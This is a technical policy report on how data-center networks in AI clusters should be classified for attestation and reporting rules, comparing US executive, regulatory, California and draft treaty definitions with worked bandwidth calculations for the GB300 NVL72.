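# Which data-center networks should count as training interconnect in attestation rules for AI clusters

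## The networks in an AI data center and what a cluster rule uses them for

A training cluster is a group of accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that train one model together and pass intermediate results to one another over a network. A data center has several networks. Very fast links connect the accelerators within a rack, switches connect the racks, and long fibre links connect the building to others. Other networks bring in training data and user requests or let technicians restart a broken server. A government that wants to keep track of large training runs can require the companies behind them to declare their clusters. But almost all the accelerators in a data center can reach one another by some route, so a cluster's boundaries depend on which links the rule counts.

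### What accelerators send each other

Training a large AI model needs more memory than one accelerator has, and would take too long on one. Each accelerator in the GB300 NVL72, a rack-sized machine from the chip maker NVIDIA, has 288 GB of fast memory, according to the totals in NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 2,000 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the parameters alone fill seven accelerators. A run that keeps ten thousand accelerators busy for two months would take one accelerator more than 1,600 years.

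Operators divide the work in four main ways and usually combine them. In data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different data and then combine their updates, an exchange called gradient synchronization. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across accelerators, which must then merge partial results several times per layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a group of consecutive layers, and each accelerator sends its output to the next. Expert parallelism suits models made of many sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which process each fragment of text. It spreads the experts over many accelerators and sends each fragment to the accelerators that hold the experts it needs.

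These exchanges put very different loads on a network. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of language models, uses the example of a small model with 128 million parameters on eight accelerators. Gradient synchronization involves 256 MB once per model update, and the amount grows in proportion to the model's size. A pipeline boundary carries about 50 MB forward and 50 MB back for each batch of data. Tensor parallelism also exchanges 50 MB at a time, but four times per layer, which works out to one exchange every 1.5 milliseconds on the forward pass. Engineers commonly put tensor parallelism on their fastest links, typically inside one server, and let the pipeline and gradient traffic cross between servers.

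That arrangement changes with the hardware. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) compares the same model on two generations of NVIDIA machines. On the rack-sized GB200 NVL72, expert parallelism over 64 accelerators runs entirely over the rack's internal links. On the older H100, much of the tuning aims to hide the delay from the same kind of traffic. A drafter therefore cannot identify the relevant network by the type of traffic it carries, because a new rack can move that traffic to another network.

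### Attestation, and why it needs a boundary

Attestation is signed evidence from a device or an operator about its identity, configuration or activity, which an outside party, the verifier, can check. For example, a network adapter can hold a secret key installed by its maker, record which firmware it is running, and sign that record. Anyone with the maker's public certificate can then confirm that the record comes from a genuine adapter and hasn't been altered since it was signed. The cluster's operator can also sign a declaration of how many accelerators it has and how it has wired them. A signature ties the operator to the declaration but doesn't guarantee that the declaration is complete, so if the operator leaves out a cable, the verifier can't detect the omission from the signature.

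An attestation rule attaches its duties to "the cluster". A cluster's total computing power is the sum over its accelerators, so the rule has to define which accelerators count. A statute can draw that line by building, by owner or by link speed. If the total passes a threshold, the operator has to report, and the contents of the report determine which halls and cabinets an inspector may ask to see.

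The size of a cluster under a rule depends on which networks the rule counts. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center of five buildings with 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators. NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range link, joins the accelerators in groups of 72, and a longer-range network joins the groups. If a rule counts only NVLink, Meta has about 1,150 clusters of 72 accelerators each. If it also counts the longer-range network, but only within each building, Meta has five clusters of roughly 16,600, assuming an even spread. If it counts the links between buildings as well, Meta has one cluster of 83,000. A reporting threshold of 50,000 accelerators, for example, would cover this site only if the rule counted links between buildings. The cluster could grow further, since Meta is building this 150-megawatt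 site as part of a one-gigawatt cluster.

A cluster rule has to specify which network links count, because the servers in a training cluster also connect to the internet. If the rule counted every link, all the world's connected accelerators would form one cluster, which would make the rule useless. A rule's training interconnect is the set of links it treats as joining accelerators into one training cluster. Its counting test is the criterion for deciding whether two groups of accelerators form one cluster.

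### The networks of one machine

NVIDIA publishes reference designs that list the parts to order and show how to wire them. The design for the GB300 NVL72 is a good example because it lists ports for every network, although NVIDIA describes the machine's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as "now in full production". According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, one GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, and NVIDIA has tested the design at up to eight racks. Each tray is a server with four GPUs, as the parts list confirms.

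Inside the rack, each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. A scale-up domain is the set of accelerators joined in this way by the fastest short-range links. In the GB300, the domain ends at the rack, and Lenovo Press's documentation of Lenovo's version rules out NVLink between racks. Other scale-up domains extend beyond one rack, so "rack" is a poor legal substitute for "scale-up domain". Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) presents as a representative case, puts 384 accelerators on one such network, and Meta's groups of 72 GB200s each span two racks.

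The back-end fabric, or scale-out network, connects accelerators in different servers and racks. Each GPU in the GB300 has its own 800 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) network adapter, and the reference design splits that bandwidth across two parallel sets of switches. The adapters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. NVIDIA offers the fabric as either InfiniBand, which has RDMA built in, or Ethernet, where RDMA is called RoCE. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* recommends this fabric for training and lists it as optional for a site that only runs finished models. The back-end fabric is therefore the natural starting point for a counting test, but its presence doesn't prove that a site does training, since an operator may install it for other work.

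Each tray also connects to a network that NVIDIA calls "converged" because it combines the front-end and storage networks, which larger operators sometimes keep separate. The front-end part links the servers to users, the internet and other services. The storage part carries training data to the servers and saved copies of the model away from them. Each tray connects through one BlueField-3, a network adapter with its own processors and two 400 Gb/s ports. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies*, the converged network also supports RoCE. It can therefore use the same transport as the back-end fabric, and a rule that counted "RDMA networks" would include both.

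The management network has three 1 Gb/s ports per tray and connects to small controllers that switch servers on and off and repair their firmware. NVIDIA physically isolates it from the machine's users.

Operators have long separated the back-end fabric from the other networks for performance. Meta (2024) described a front-end network for reading in data, saving models and logging, and an independent back-end network for training. *DualPath* (2026), a paper on storage traffic in AI data centers, explains that the usual split stops bulk reads and writes from disturbing the time-critical exchange between GPUs. Nobody designed the split as evidence for an inspector, and an operator gives it up when it costs too much. To save money, NVIDIA's own two-rack version of the GB300 design runs back-end and front-end traffic through the same physical switches and separates them only with virtual networks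 (VLANs), which are set in the switch software. From four racks upward, the back-end fabric has its own switches again.

*Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines an "AI fabric" as a dedicated back-end network that is separate from the front-end management and storage network. This definition suits the draft's purpose, laboratory testing, but if a rule copied it, someone could argue that 144 accelerators in two racks have no AI fabric.

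### The rates in one unit

Vendors quote the speeds of these networks in ways that do not compare. NVLink figures come in gigabytes per second, with both directions added together. Ethernet and InfiniBand figures come in gigabits per second, for one direction. A byte is eight bits, so the conversion has two steps:

1,800 GB/s in both directions ÷ 2 = 900 GB/s in one direction

900 GB/s × 8 = 7,200 Gb/s in one direction

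*LatentMoE* (2026), a paper on model design, also uses 900 GB/s per direction for the GB200, which has the same NVLink rate. NVIDIA's rack total of 130 terabytes per second matches 72 GPUs at 1,800 GB/s. NVLink is nine times as fast as the back-end fabric. Dividing the brochure numbers, 1,800 for NVLink and 800 for the fabric, gives a ratio of only a little over two, because the first is in gigabytes per second for both directions combined and the second is in gigabits per second for one direction.

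| Network in the GB300 NVL72 | Vendor's figure | Gb/s per accelerator, one direction | Relative to the back-end fabric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up domain (NVLink) | 1,800 GB/s per GPU, both directions | 7,200 | 9 |
| Back-end fabric | 800 Gb/s per GPU | 800 | 1 |
| Merged storage and front-end network | 2 × 400 Gb/s per tray | 200 | 1/4 |
| Management network | 3 × 1 Gb/s per tray | 0.75 | about 1/1,070 |

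Even the manufacturer's documents can mislead on this point. NVIDIA's hardware page describes its recommended back-end rates as "per GPU" but gives a minimum of 400 GB/s, with "8x 400 Gb/s" in brackets. That minimum is the combined rate of eight 400 Gb/s adapters, not the rate of one accelerator. A declaration form should specify the unit, the direction and the denominator, or even honest operators will report figures that can't be compared.

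The 200 Gb/s figure for the front-end network is a sum of port speeds, which is more than the hardware can handle. NVIDIA says one BlueField-3 can handle about 480 Gb/s in total, or about 120 Gb/s for each of the four GPUs, which is 15 percent of the back-end rate. For storage, NVIDIA promises up to 40 GB/s per tray, or 80 Gb/s per GPU. Counting ports and measuring traffic will give different numbers for the same tray, so a rule has to state which method applies.

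The ratio of front-end to back-end bandwidth varies between systems. Meta's GB200 site also has 800 Gb/s per accelerator on the back-end and 200 Gb/s on the front-end, a ratio of one quarter, but only because Meta redesigned the rack. Ardestani and colleagues report that NVIDIA's reference design for that generation gave each GPU half as much back-end bandwidth, which would have made the ratio one half. In the older Hopper generation that *DualPath* describes, each GPU had 400 Gb/s on the back-end and eight GPUs shared a storage adapter of up to 400 Gb/s, a ratio of one eighth. For the new Vera Rubin machine, NVIDIA lists 1,600 Gb/s per GPU on the back-end and 800 Gb/s per four-GPU tray through the BlueField, which is again one eighth. A rule that used a fixed ratio to tell the two networks apart would have to allow for this range, from one eighth to one half.

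Cut bandwidth is the total data rate, in one direction, of all links between two groups of accelerators. It is a better guide to whether the two groups form one cluster than the data rate of each accelerator. Take one GB300 rack as the first group and the other racks of an eight-rack installation as the second. NVLink, the fastest network, contributes nothing to the cut because none of its cables leaves the rack. The back-end fabric contributes 72 × 800 Gb/s, or 57.6 terabits per second (Tb/s), and the front-end network contributes 18 × 800 Gb/s, or 14.4 Tb/s by port speed. The front-end network is much slower where it connects to the rest of the customer's network. NVIDIA asks for at least 25 Gb/s per GPU there, which makes 1.8 Tb/s for a rack's worth of accelerators. A rule that assigns the front-end network a single speed will therefore be wrong either between neighbouring racks or at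 the cluster's edge.

### Links between buildings, and the question for a rule

The GB300 design covers only the networks inside the installation. The data-center interconnect consists of the links that join networks in different buildings or sites. The rack does not determine the bandwidth of these links. The operator decides how much fibre to lay or lease and what equipment to put at each end, so the interconnect can range from a low-bandwidth link for backups to one with enough bandwidth for training.

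Opinions differ on whether a network between data centers can join distant accelerators into one cluster. NVIDIA advertises its "scale-across" product line, Spectrum-XGS, as a way to turn distributed data centers into one training fabric. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) puts racks and data centers under a single heading, "scale-out". *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), however, claims that frontier training cannot spread across distant data centers, however much bandwidth connects them. It argues from the speed of light in fibre that if a signal may take one millisecond to go out and back, the cluster must fit within a radius of about 50 km. Vendor advertising is weak evidence that such training works well, but the 50 km figure depends on the one-millisecond limit. The same paper allows "a few milliseconds" elsewhere, which would increase the radius in proportion. Gradient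 synchronization also happens far less often than the exchanges of tensor parallelism, so it can tolerate longer delays. Even a 50 km radius covers every building of a large campus and most of a metropolitan area.

The paper also shows that the industry's terms are too ambiguous for a legal text to rely on. It uses "scale-up" for the network of an entire training cluster, while NVIDIA and AMD use the word for the links within a rack. A rule that counted "scale-up links" without defining the term would cover 72 accelerators on one reading and a metropolitan region on the other. NVIDIA calls the back-end fabric the "East/West" network and the merged front-end and storage network the "North/South" network. These terms originally described directions of traffic, and an operator can send either kind of traffic over either set of cables.

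The management network should not count as training interconnect, because it runs at less than a thousandth of the back-end rate. NVLink clearly should, since it joins accelerators for training, but if it were the only link that counted, no GB300 cluster would be larger than 72 accelerators. The back-end fabric should also count, because it exists to connect accelerators for training. It is harder to classify a front-end network with RoCE and a quarter of the back-end's bandwidth, or fibre between buildings whose capacity only the operator knows. Whether either should count depends on how much data a training run has to move across the link, and how quickly.

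## How existing rules and drafts define a connected cluster

At least four documents define a connected cluster. Three are President Biden's 2023 executive order, a regulation the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, and a bill from California's legislature the same year. The fourth, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains model articles for a treaty that would halt work towards AI far more capable than people. None of the four definitions is in force. New drafters will probably still start from their wording, but applying it to a real machine makes its gaps obvious.

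### The wording and the numbers

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which clusters had to be reported and supplied an interim definition. The interim definition covered clusters whose machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

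Later summaries tend to omit the first condition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through hardware, mentions only the capacity and the bandwidth. A drafter who relied on it would wrongly think that the order covered clusters spread across multiple sites.

The order used the same definition for foreign customers of US cloud companies. Under that provision, a training run was reportable if it took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met all three conditions. A foreign customer who split such a run between two data centers, each with a capacity below 10^20 operations per second, would have fallen outside the interim criterion. Domestic developers had to report any run of more than 10^26 operations, whatever network it used.

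Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) that September. It kept "transitively connected by data center networking" but raised the network speed threshold to more than 300 Gbit/s and dropped co-location. It also measured computing speed without sparsity, a mode in which chips skip zeros, allowing vendors to quote higher speeds. BIS did not explain the figure of 300. Network ports commonly run at 100, 200, 400 or 800 Gbit/s, so BIS may have wanted to exclude networks built from 200 Gbit/s ports, which the order's threshold of 100 would have included. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

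California's SB 1047 used a definition closer to the order's. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second that "can be used for training artificial intelligence". The copy in the AI law database AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, has the same network clause. Neither version mentions co-location. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, operators of clusters that met the definition had "know your customer" duties and had to be able to shut down resources being used to train an advanced model.

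In September 2024, federal officials proposed a threshold of 300 Gb/s, while California's bill still used 100 Gb/s for much the same purpose. Neither number seems to be based on a calculation of how much bandwidth training needs.

| Text | Computing capacity | Network speed | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | over 100 Gb/s | a single data center |
| Commerce proposal | over 10^20, without sparsity | over 300 Gb/s | no condition |
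| SB 1047 | at least 10^20 | over 100 Gb/s | no condition |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | over 16 H100-equivalents | over 25 Gb/s in total, as one of three alternatives | co-location suffices by itself |

### What "transitively connected" means

All three US definitions depend on the phrase "transitively connected". The Commerce proposal defines a dozen terms, including "company" and "United States", but not this one. In mathematics, a relation is transitive if, whenever A is related to B and B is related to C, A is also related to C. Applied to a network, this means that two machines belong to the same cluster if they are connected by a chain of links that each exceed the threshold speed.

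A rule needs some phrase of this kind because servers in different racks are rarely cabled directly to each other. Traffic from one GB300 tray to a tray in another rack, for example, passes through switches. If the rule did not count indirect connections, an operator could argue that each server connects only to a switch and that no two servers connect to each other.

The chain does not account for how much data can cross it. Suppose an operator has two halls of 10,000 accelerators, each with its own back-end fabric, and connects them with a single 400 Gb/s fibre. Every step in the chain exceeds 300 Gb/s, so under the Commerce wording the two halls count as one cluster of 20,000 accelerators. But if all the accelerators in one hall send data over the fibre at once, each gets 0.04 Gb/s, which is 1/20,000 of the 800 Gb/s that a GB300's back-end provides.

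If a hundred links of 100 Gb/s each replace that fibre, the cut bandwidth between the halls rises from 400 to 10,000 Gb/s. But no single link is faster than 100 Gb/s, and both US thresholds require more than that. A link-by-link test therefore treats the halls as two clusters, even though their connection is 25 times as strong as the single fibre that made them one cluster. An official could avoid this result by adding the parallel links together, which the wording neither forbids nor requires.

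The chain also needs an endpoint, or it would extend over fast internet links. In the executive order, the co-location condition stopped the chain at the data center. In the Commerce proposal and SB 1047, only the words "data center networking" can stop it. In the preamble to its proposal, Commerce omits even those words and asks for comments on machines connected by "networking of over 300 Gbit/s".

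### The GB300 under the US definitions

An eight-rack GB300 installation has 576 accelerators, so each would have to perform about 1.7 × 10^17 operations per second for the installation to reach 10^20. That is about 175 times the rate of NVIDIA's older H100, which Scher and colleagues put at 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. No accelerator comes close, so the installation falls outside all three US definitions whichever networks count. The network clause starts to matter at tens of thousands of accelerators, so the rest of this test assumes a much larger site with the same ports on every tray.

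The back-end fabric easily meets the speed threshold at 800 Gb/s per accelerator. If one back-end fabric joins all the racks, they form one cluster regardless of the front-end network. The front-end matters when the back-end doesn't connect every rack. An operator that only runs finished models may omit the back-end fabric, or may build two halls with separate back-end fabrics and a shared front-end. In either case, the size of the cluster depends on whether the front-end is fast enough and whether it counts as "data center networking".

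A network's speed depends on whether it is measured per port, per server or per accelerator. The US texts set thresholds for "networking" between "machines" but don't specify which measure to use.

| Measurement of the GB300's merged front-end and storage network | Gb/s | Over 100? | Over 300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One port | 400 | yes | yes |
| One tray, both ports added | 800 | yes | yes |
| One tray, the rate its adapter can handle | about 480 | yes | yes |
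| One accelerator's share of the port speed | 200 | yes | no |
| One accelerator's share of the adapter's rate | about 120 | yes | no |
| One accelerator, NVIDIA's minimum at the edge of the installation | 25 | no | no |

"Machine" most naturally means a server, here a tray, so the first three rows reflect the better reading. On that reading, the front-end network exceeds both thresholds. But an operator who divides by four accelerators gets a figure below 300, and nothing in the Commerce proposal rules out that calculation.

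In ordinary English, "data center networking" includes the front-end network. The references to training don't narrow the phrase, because "for training AI" in the two federal texts describes the computing capacity, and "can be used for training" in SB 1047 describes the set of machines. An operator could reasonably argue that the front-end falls outside the rules' purpose, since the government wanted to find training clusters and front-end switches mostly carry user requests and stored files, but the plain wording is against this. Under that wording, a large site that only runs finished models would count as one reportable cluster because of its front-end alone, which BIS may or may not have intended.

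### A building, a campus or no limit

Section 4.2 of the order, which contains the co-location condition, doesn't define "datacenter" either. Meta's GB200 site has five buildings with roughly 16,600 accelerators each. If each building is a data center, it reaches 10^20 operations per second only if each accelerator performs 6 × 10^15, about six times the H100's 16-bit rate. If the whole campus is one data center, 1.2 × 10^15 per accelerator is enough.

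The count also depends on the number format, because accelerators perform more operations per second on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. A "theoretical maximum" of "integer or floating-point operations" seems to refer to the fastest format. The words "for training AI" might limit the choice to formats that developers use for training, though those change over time. BIS settled how to treat sparsity and counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, but it left the format open.

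*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes a dataset of large AI systems, uses the campus as its boundary. It rejects a one-building limit because that could miss well-connected accelerators that span several buildings. It also rejects a functional definition, which would count any system capable of training a large model, because applying it requires facts about network architecture that public reports almost never contain. The second reason is weaker for a government, which can demand those facts. The paper also notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models on chips spread over several campuses, which counts against any limit based on location, including the paper's own.

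BIS removed the limit, which moved the problem to the network clause. "Data center networking" may mean networking inside a data center, which excludes the fibre between Meta's buildings, or it may mean the kind of high-speed networking that data centers use, which includes that fibre if it is fast enough. The preamble uses only the word "networking", which supports the wider meaning, but a preamble isn't the rule. Meta's lawyers could have declared either one cluster or five in good faith.

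### The draft treaty's three alternatives

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty meant to cover far smaller clusters. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. To enforce these rules, governments would move every "covered chip cluster" into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

Under the draft, a covered chip cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit is about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, roughly 6,300 times lower than 10^20. The draft weights operations in other formats by bit length, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This removes the ambiguity over formats in the US texts.

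The notes to Article V explain the choice of 16. At 8-bit precision and half of their maximum rate, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with undeclared chips could hardly complete a banned run. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, more than most hobbyists could afford. The limit is also about as low as the authors think governments could enforce. They expect data centers with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find and those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

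Chips form a "networked cluster" under the draft if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between distinct hosts or chassis adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

A co-location test can count servers as one cluster even if no network connects them. One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is three eight-way H100 servers in the same building, with no mention of a link between them. Nobody has to inspect the wiring to apply this test, which is useful because wiring is easy to change. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also includes systems without an adequate network, because an operator can retrofit one comparatively easily.

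According to the notes to Article II, the figure of 25 Gbit/s is a compromise. It had to be higher than the speed of internet connections outside data centers, so that ordinary users wouldn't break the treaty by accident, but low enough to make it difficult to train a model across several groups of chips that each stay under 16 H100-equivalents. The notes include no calculation of how much training a 25 Gbit/s link would support.

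The draft defines the figure as a "sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis" without saying which hosts go into the sum. If the sum covers every host in the group, enough slow links will meet the condition. Even the management network of a GB300 rack would meet it, because the management ports on the rack's 18 trays add up to 54 Gb/s. If the sum covers only two hosts at a time, the same network provides 3 Gb/s and fails. The second reading is more sensible but protects less, since an operator could spread a training run over many hosts with slow links between each pair.

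The third condition closes that gap because it has no speed requirement. Chips on different continents form one cluster if they work on the same job. "Workloads" isn't limited to training, so chips that jointly run a finished model count too. This condition comes closest to what a regulator wants to know, but it depends on what the chips are doing, which an inspector can't establish from cables and switches alone.

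The definition of a covered cluster also contains a drafting slip that a negotiator would want to fix. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, and "any set" could literally mean 17 H100s in 17 different countries, which would make the three conditions redundant. This reading is presumably unintended, since the notes to Article V refer to "sets of interconnected chips".

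One GB300 rack passes the limit if each of its 72 accelerators is equivalent to more than about a quarter of an H100, and the draft already lists the preceding model, the GB200 NVL72, as a covered cluster. Co-location then brings in every other rack in the building, whether or not the front-end is a training network. Each building of Meta's site would be covered too, with or without fibre between them. Because the limit is so low, the network conditions affect how many clusters a large operator declares but seldom whether it must declare any. They matter most for an operator with a dozen H100s in each of several places. With a limit of 10^20, by contrast, where the cluster boundary is drawn can decide whether the operator has any duty.

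The authors call their numbers guesses that need further study, and they accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

### What happened to the texts

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (CustomsMobile, notes to the US Code). A further order required officials to review all regulations and other actions taken under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025), presumably including the Commerce proposal. AGORA listed that proposal as not finalized in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and it seems to have been neither finalized nor formally withdrawn since. BIS had based the proposal on its survey powers under the Defense Production Act as well as on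 the order, so a later administration might revive it without a new statute if Congress keeps those powers in force.

BIS asked for comments on its technical thresholds, but no published comment on the network speed has been found. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, dealt with who should be able to report and recommended a voluntary route for company staff and third parties.

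No law of 2025 or 2026 appears to use a network criterion, although there are too many state and foreign bills to be sure. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its duties on large developers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a revenue threshold of $500 million for them and a compute threshold for their models. A federal order of July 2025, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines a data center project by more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load. Legislators who regulate companies, models or buildings can avoid defining a cluster's boundaries, but a rule that requires operators to attest a cluster's hardware has to define them.

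Under the Commerce proposal, reporting would also have depended on how a company read the definition. A company that believed it had a qualifying cluster would have notified BIS by email, and BIS would then have sent questions. Those questions had to cover training activities, model weights, safety tests, and other matters of model safety or national security, but the proposal does not list the cluster's wiring as a topic. A company that read "data center networking" narrowly would have sent no email, and BIS would have had no occasion to ask about its cables. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that all three jurisdictions it compares relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of detecting runs spread across reporting boundaries. The draft treaty, by contrast, would require each government to submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days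 and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips, their serial numbers where available, and their "associated interconnects".

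## How much bandwidth is enough to train across a link

Two groups of accelerators can train one model together if the link between them carries their exchanges fast enough that they don't sit idle for too long. Under data parallelism, the groups exchange gradients, which are the corrections that each copy of the model computes from its share of the data, one number per parameter. How long the exchange takes depends on the size of the model, the number of groups and the bandwidth out of each group.

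### Combining gradients between racks

Engineers often arrange the exchange as a ring. With N groups, each group cuts its gradients into N equal parts. It passes one part to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds each group holds one part that includes the contributions of all N. Another N − 1 rounds carry the finished parts to every group. Each group has then sent 2(N − 1) parts, each 1/N of the whole:

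time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × size of the gradients ÷ bandwidth out of one group

The factor in front is 1 for two groups and 1.98 for a hundred. It never reaches 2, so the number of groups hardly matters beyond the first few.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates training traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, at ten seconds per step (one update of the model). The same figures can also be used for the GB300. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 1.342 TB. If each rack of 72 accelerators holds one copy of the model and there are many racks, each accelerator exchanges its 1/72 of the gradients with the accelerators in the same position in other racks, so all the ports are in use at once.

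2 × 1.342 TB = 2.684 TB, or 21.5 terabits, out of each rack per step

21.5 Tb ÷ 57.6 Tb/s = 0.37 seconds on the back-end fabric

| Path out of the rack | Tb/s per rack, one direction | Time to combine gradients | Length of a 10-second step if the accelerators wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-end fabric | 57.6 | 0.37 s | 10.4 s |
| Front-end network at port speed | 14.4 | 1.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Front-end network at the storage rate, 40 GB/s per tray | 5.76 | 3.7 s | 13.7 s |
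| Front-end network at the installation's edge, 25 Gb/s per accelerator | 1.8 | 12 s | 22 s |
| A single 25 Gb/s link per rack | 0.025 | 14 minutes | 14.5 minutes |

At port speed, this model would train over the front-end network at about nine tenths of its speed on the back-end fabric. Port speed overstates the network's real throughput, but even at the 40 GB/s per tray that NVIDIA promises for storage, training would run at three quarters of the back-end speed. At 25 Gb/s per rack, the accelerators would be idle 99 percent of the time.

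The most important assumption behind these times is that a whole copy of the model fits in one rack. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB of fast memory. Training commonly needs around 16 bytes per parameter, including optimizer state, which makes 10.7 TB here, so a copy fits. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a model of the same size on smaller machines. DeepSeek used 2,048 accelerators in servers of eight, with 16 pipeline stages and each stage's experts spread over 64 accelerators. One copy of the experts therefore occupied 1,024 accelerators, and the links between servers carried expert and pipeline traffic as well as gradients. The times in the table are close to the minimum that training requires. A rule needs that lower figure because an operator who wants to stay under a threshold will choose the layout that sends the least data.

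Ten seconds is a reasonable round number for a training step. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports a measured step time of 19.9 seconds on the 2,048 accelerators. With longer steps, the exchange takes up a smaller share of the run.

Real networks also fall short of their port speeds. Yoon and Yu (2026), in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, measured 32.5 GB/s on 400 Gb/s InfiniBand, or 65 percent of the nominal 50 GB/s, while Zhao and colleagues got more than 40 GB/s per accelerator from similar adapters. At 65 percent, the front-end exchange takes 2.3 seconds instead of 1.5. Many operators also give the upper tiers of a network less capacity than the combined total of its ports, which would lengthen the exchange further. However, accelerators can start sending gradients before they finish computing the rest, so part of the exchange overlaps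 with computation. Delay matters little at this scale because a ring of 1,000 racks has 1,998 rounds, which add 0.02 seconds at ten microseconds each.

### Two large halls

The numbers are different when the groups are large. If two halls each have their own back-end fabric, the accelerators in each hall first combine their gradients among themselves, which takes well under a second by the arithmetic above. Each hall then sends the other a single set of combined gradients. With N = 2, 1.342 TB (10.7 terabits) crosses in each direction, whether a hall has a thousand accelerators or a hundred thousand.

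To complete the exchange in one second, the operator needs a cut bandwidth of 10.7 Tb/s, which 27 ports of 400 Gb/s provide. If the exchange can take the whole ten seconds of a step, three ports are enough, but the operator would have to apply each update one step late, which is a small change to the training method.

Split among the accelerators in a hall, 10.7 Tb/s comes to 10.7 Gb/s each for 1,000 accelerators, about 1 Gb/s for 10,000, and about 0.1 Gb/s for 100,000, but the link supports training equally well in all three cases. A rule that ignored links below 1 Gb/s per accelerator, which is 1/800 of the back-end rate of a GB300, would allow up to 10 Tb/s between halls of 10,000, enough to combine their gradients in 1.1 seconds. Such a rule would allow more bandwidth between bigger halls, so a drafter should state the limit as a total for the whole cut. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for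 Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions an adjustable cap on total interconnect bandwidth as one way to stop chips from forming large clusters.

By the same reasoning, the single 400 Gb/s fibre between two halls of 10,000 accelerators each could support training, even though it provides only 0.04 Gb/s per accelerator. It carries one set of gradients in 27 seconds, so training would run at roughly a quarter to a third of full speed, depending on how much of the exchange overlaps with computation. Most of the capacity of two expensive halls would go unused, but an operator with a reason to hide a run might accept that.

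A threshold for total bandwidth also has to rise as models grow. A model with ten trillion parameters has 15 times as many gradients as this one, so it needs 15 times the bandwidth to send them with the same delay.

An operator can instead use pipeline parallelism, with half of the model's layers in each hall. The link then carries the intermediate results for every token (the fragment of text that a model processes as a unit) and the corresponding corrections in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues report 272.8 billion tokens a day at 19.9 seconds per step, or 63 million tokens per step. The intermediate results for each token are about 7,000 two-byte numbers, so if they cross between the halls once, the link would carry about 0.9 TB in each direction per step, a third less than for the gradients. A limit based on gradients alone would be slightly too high for this model, and more so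 for a run with smaller batches.

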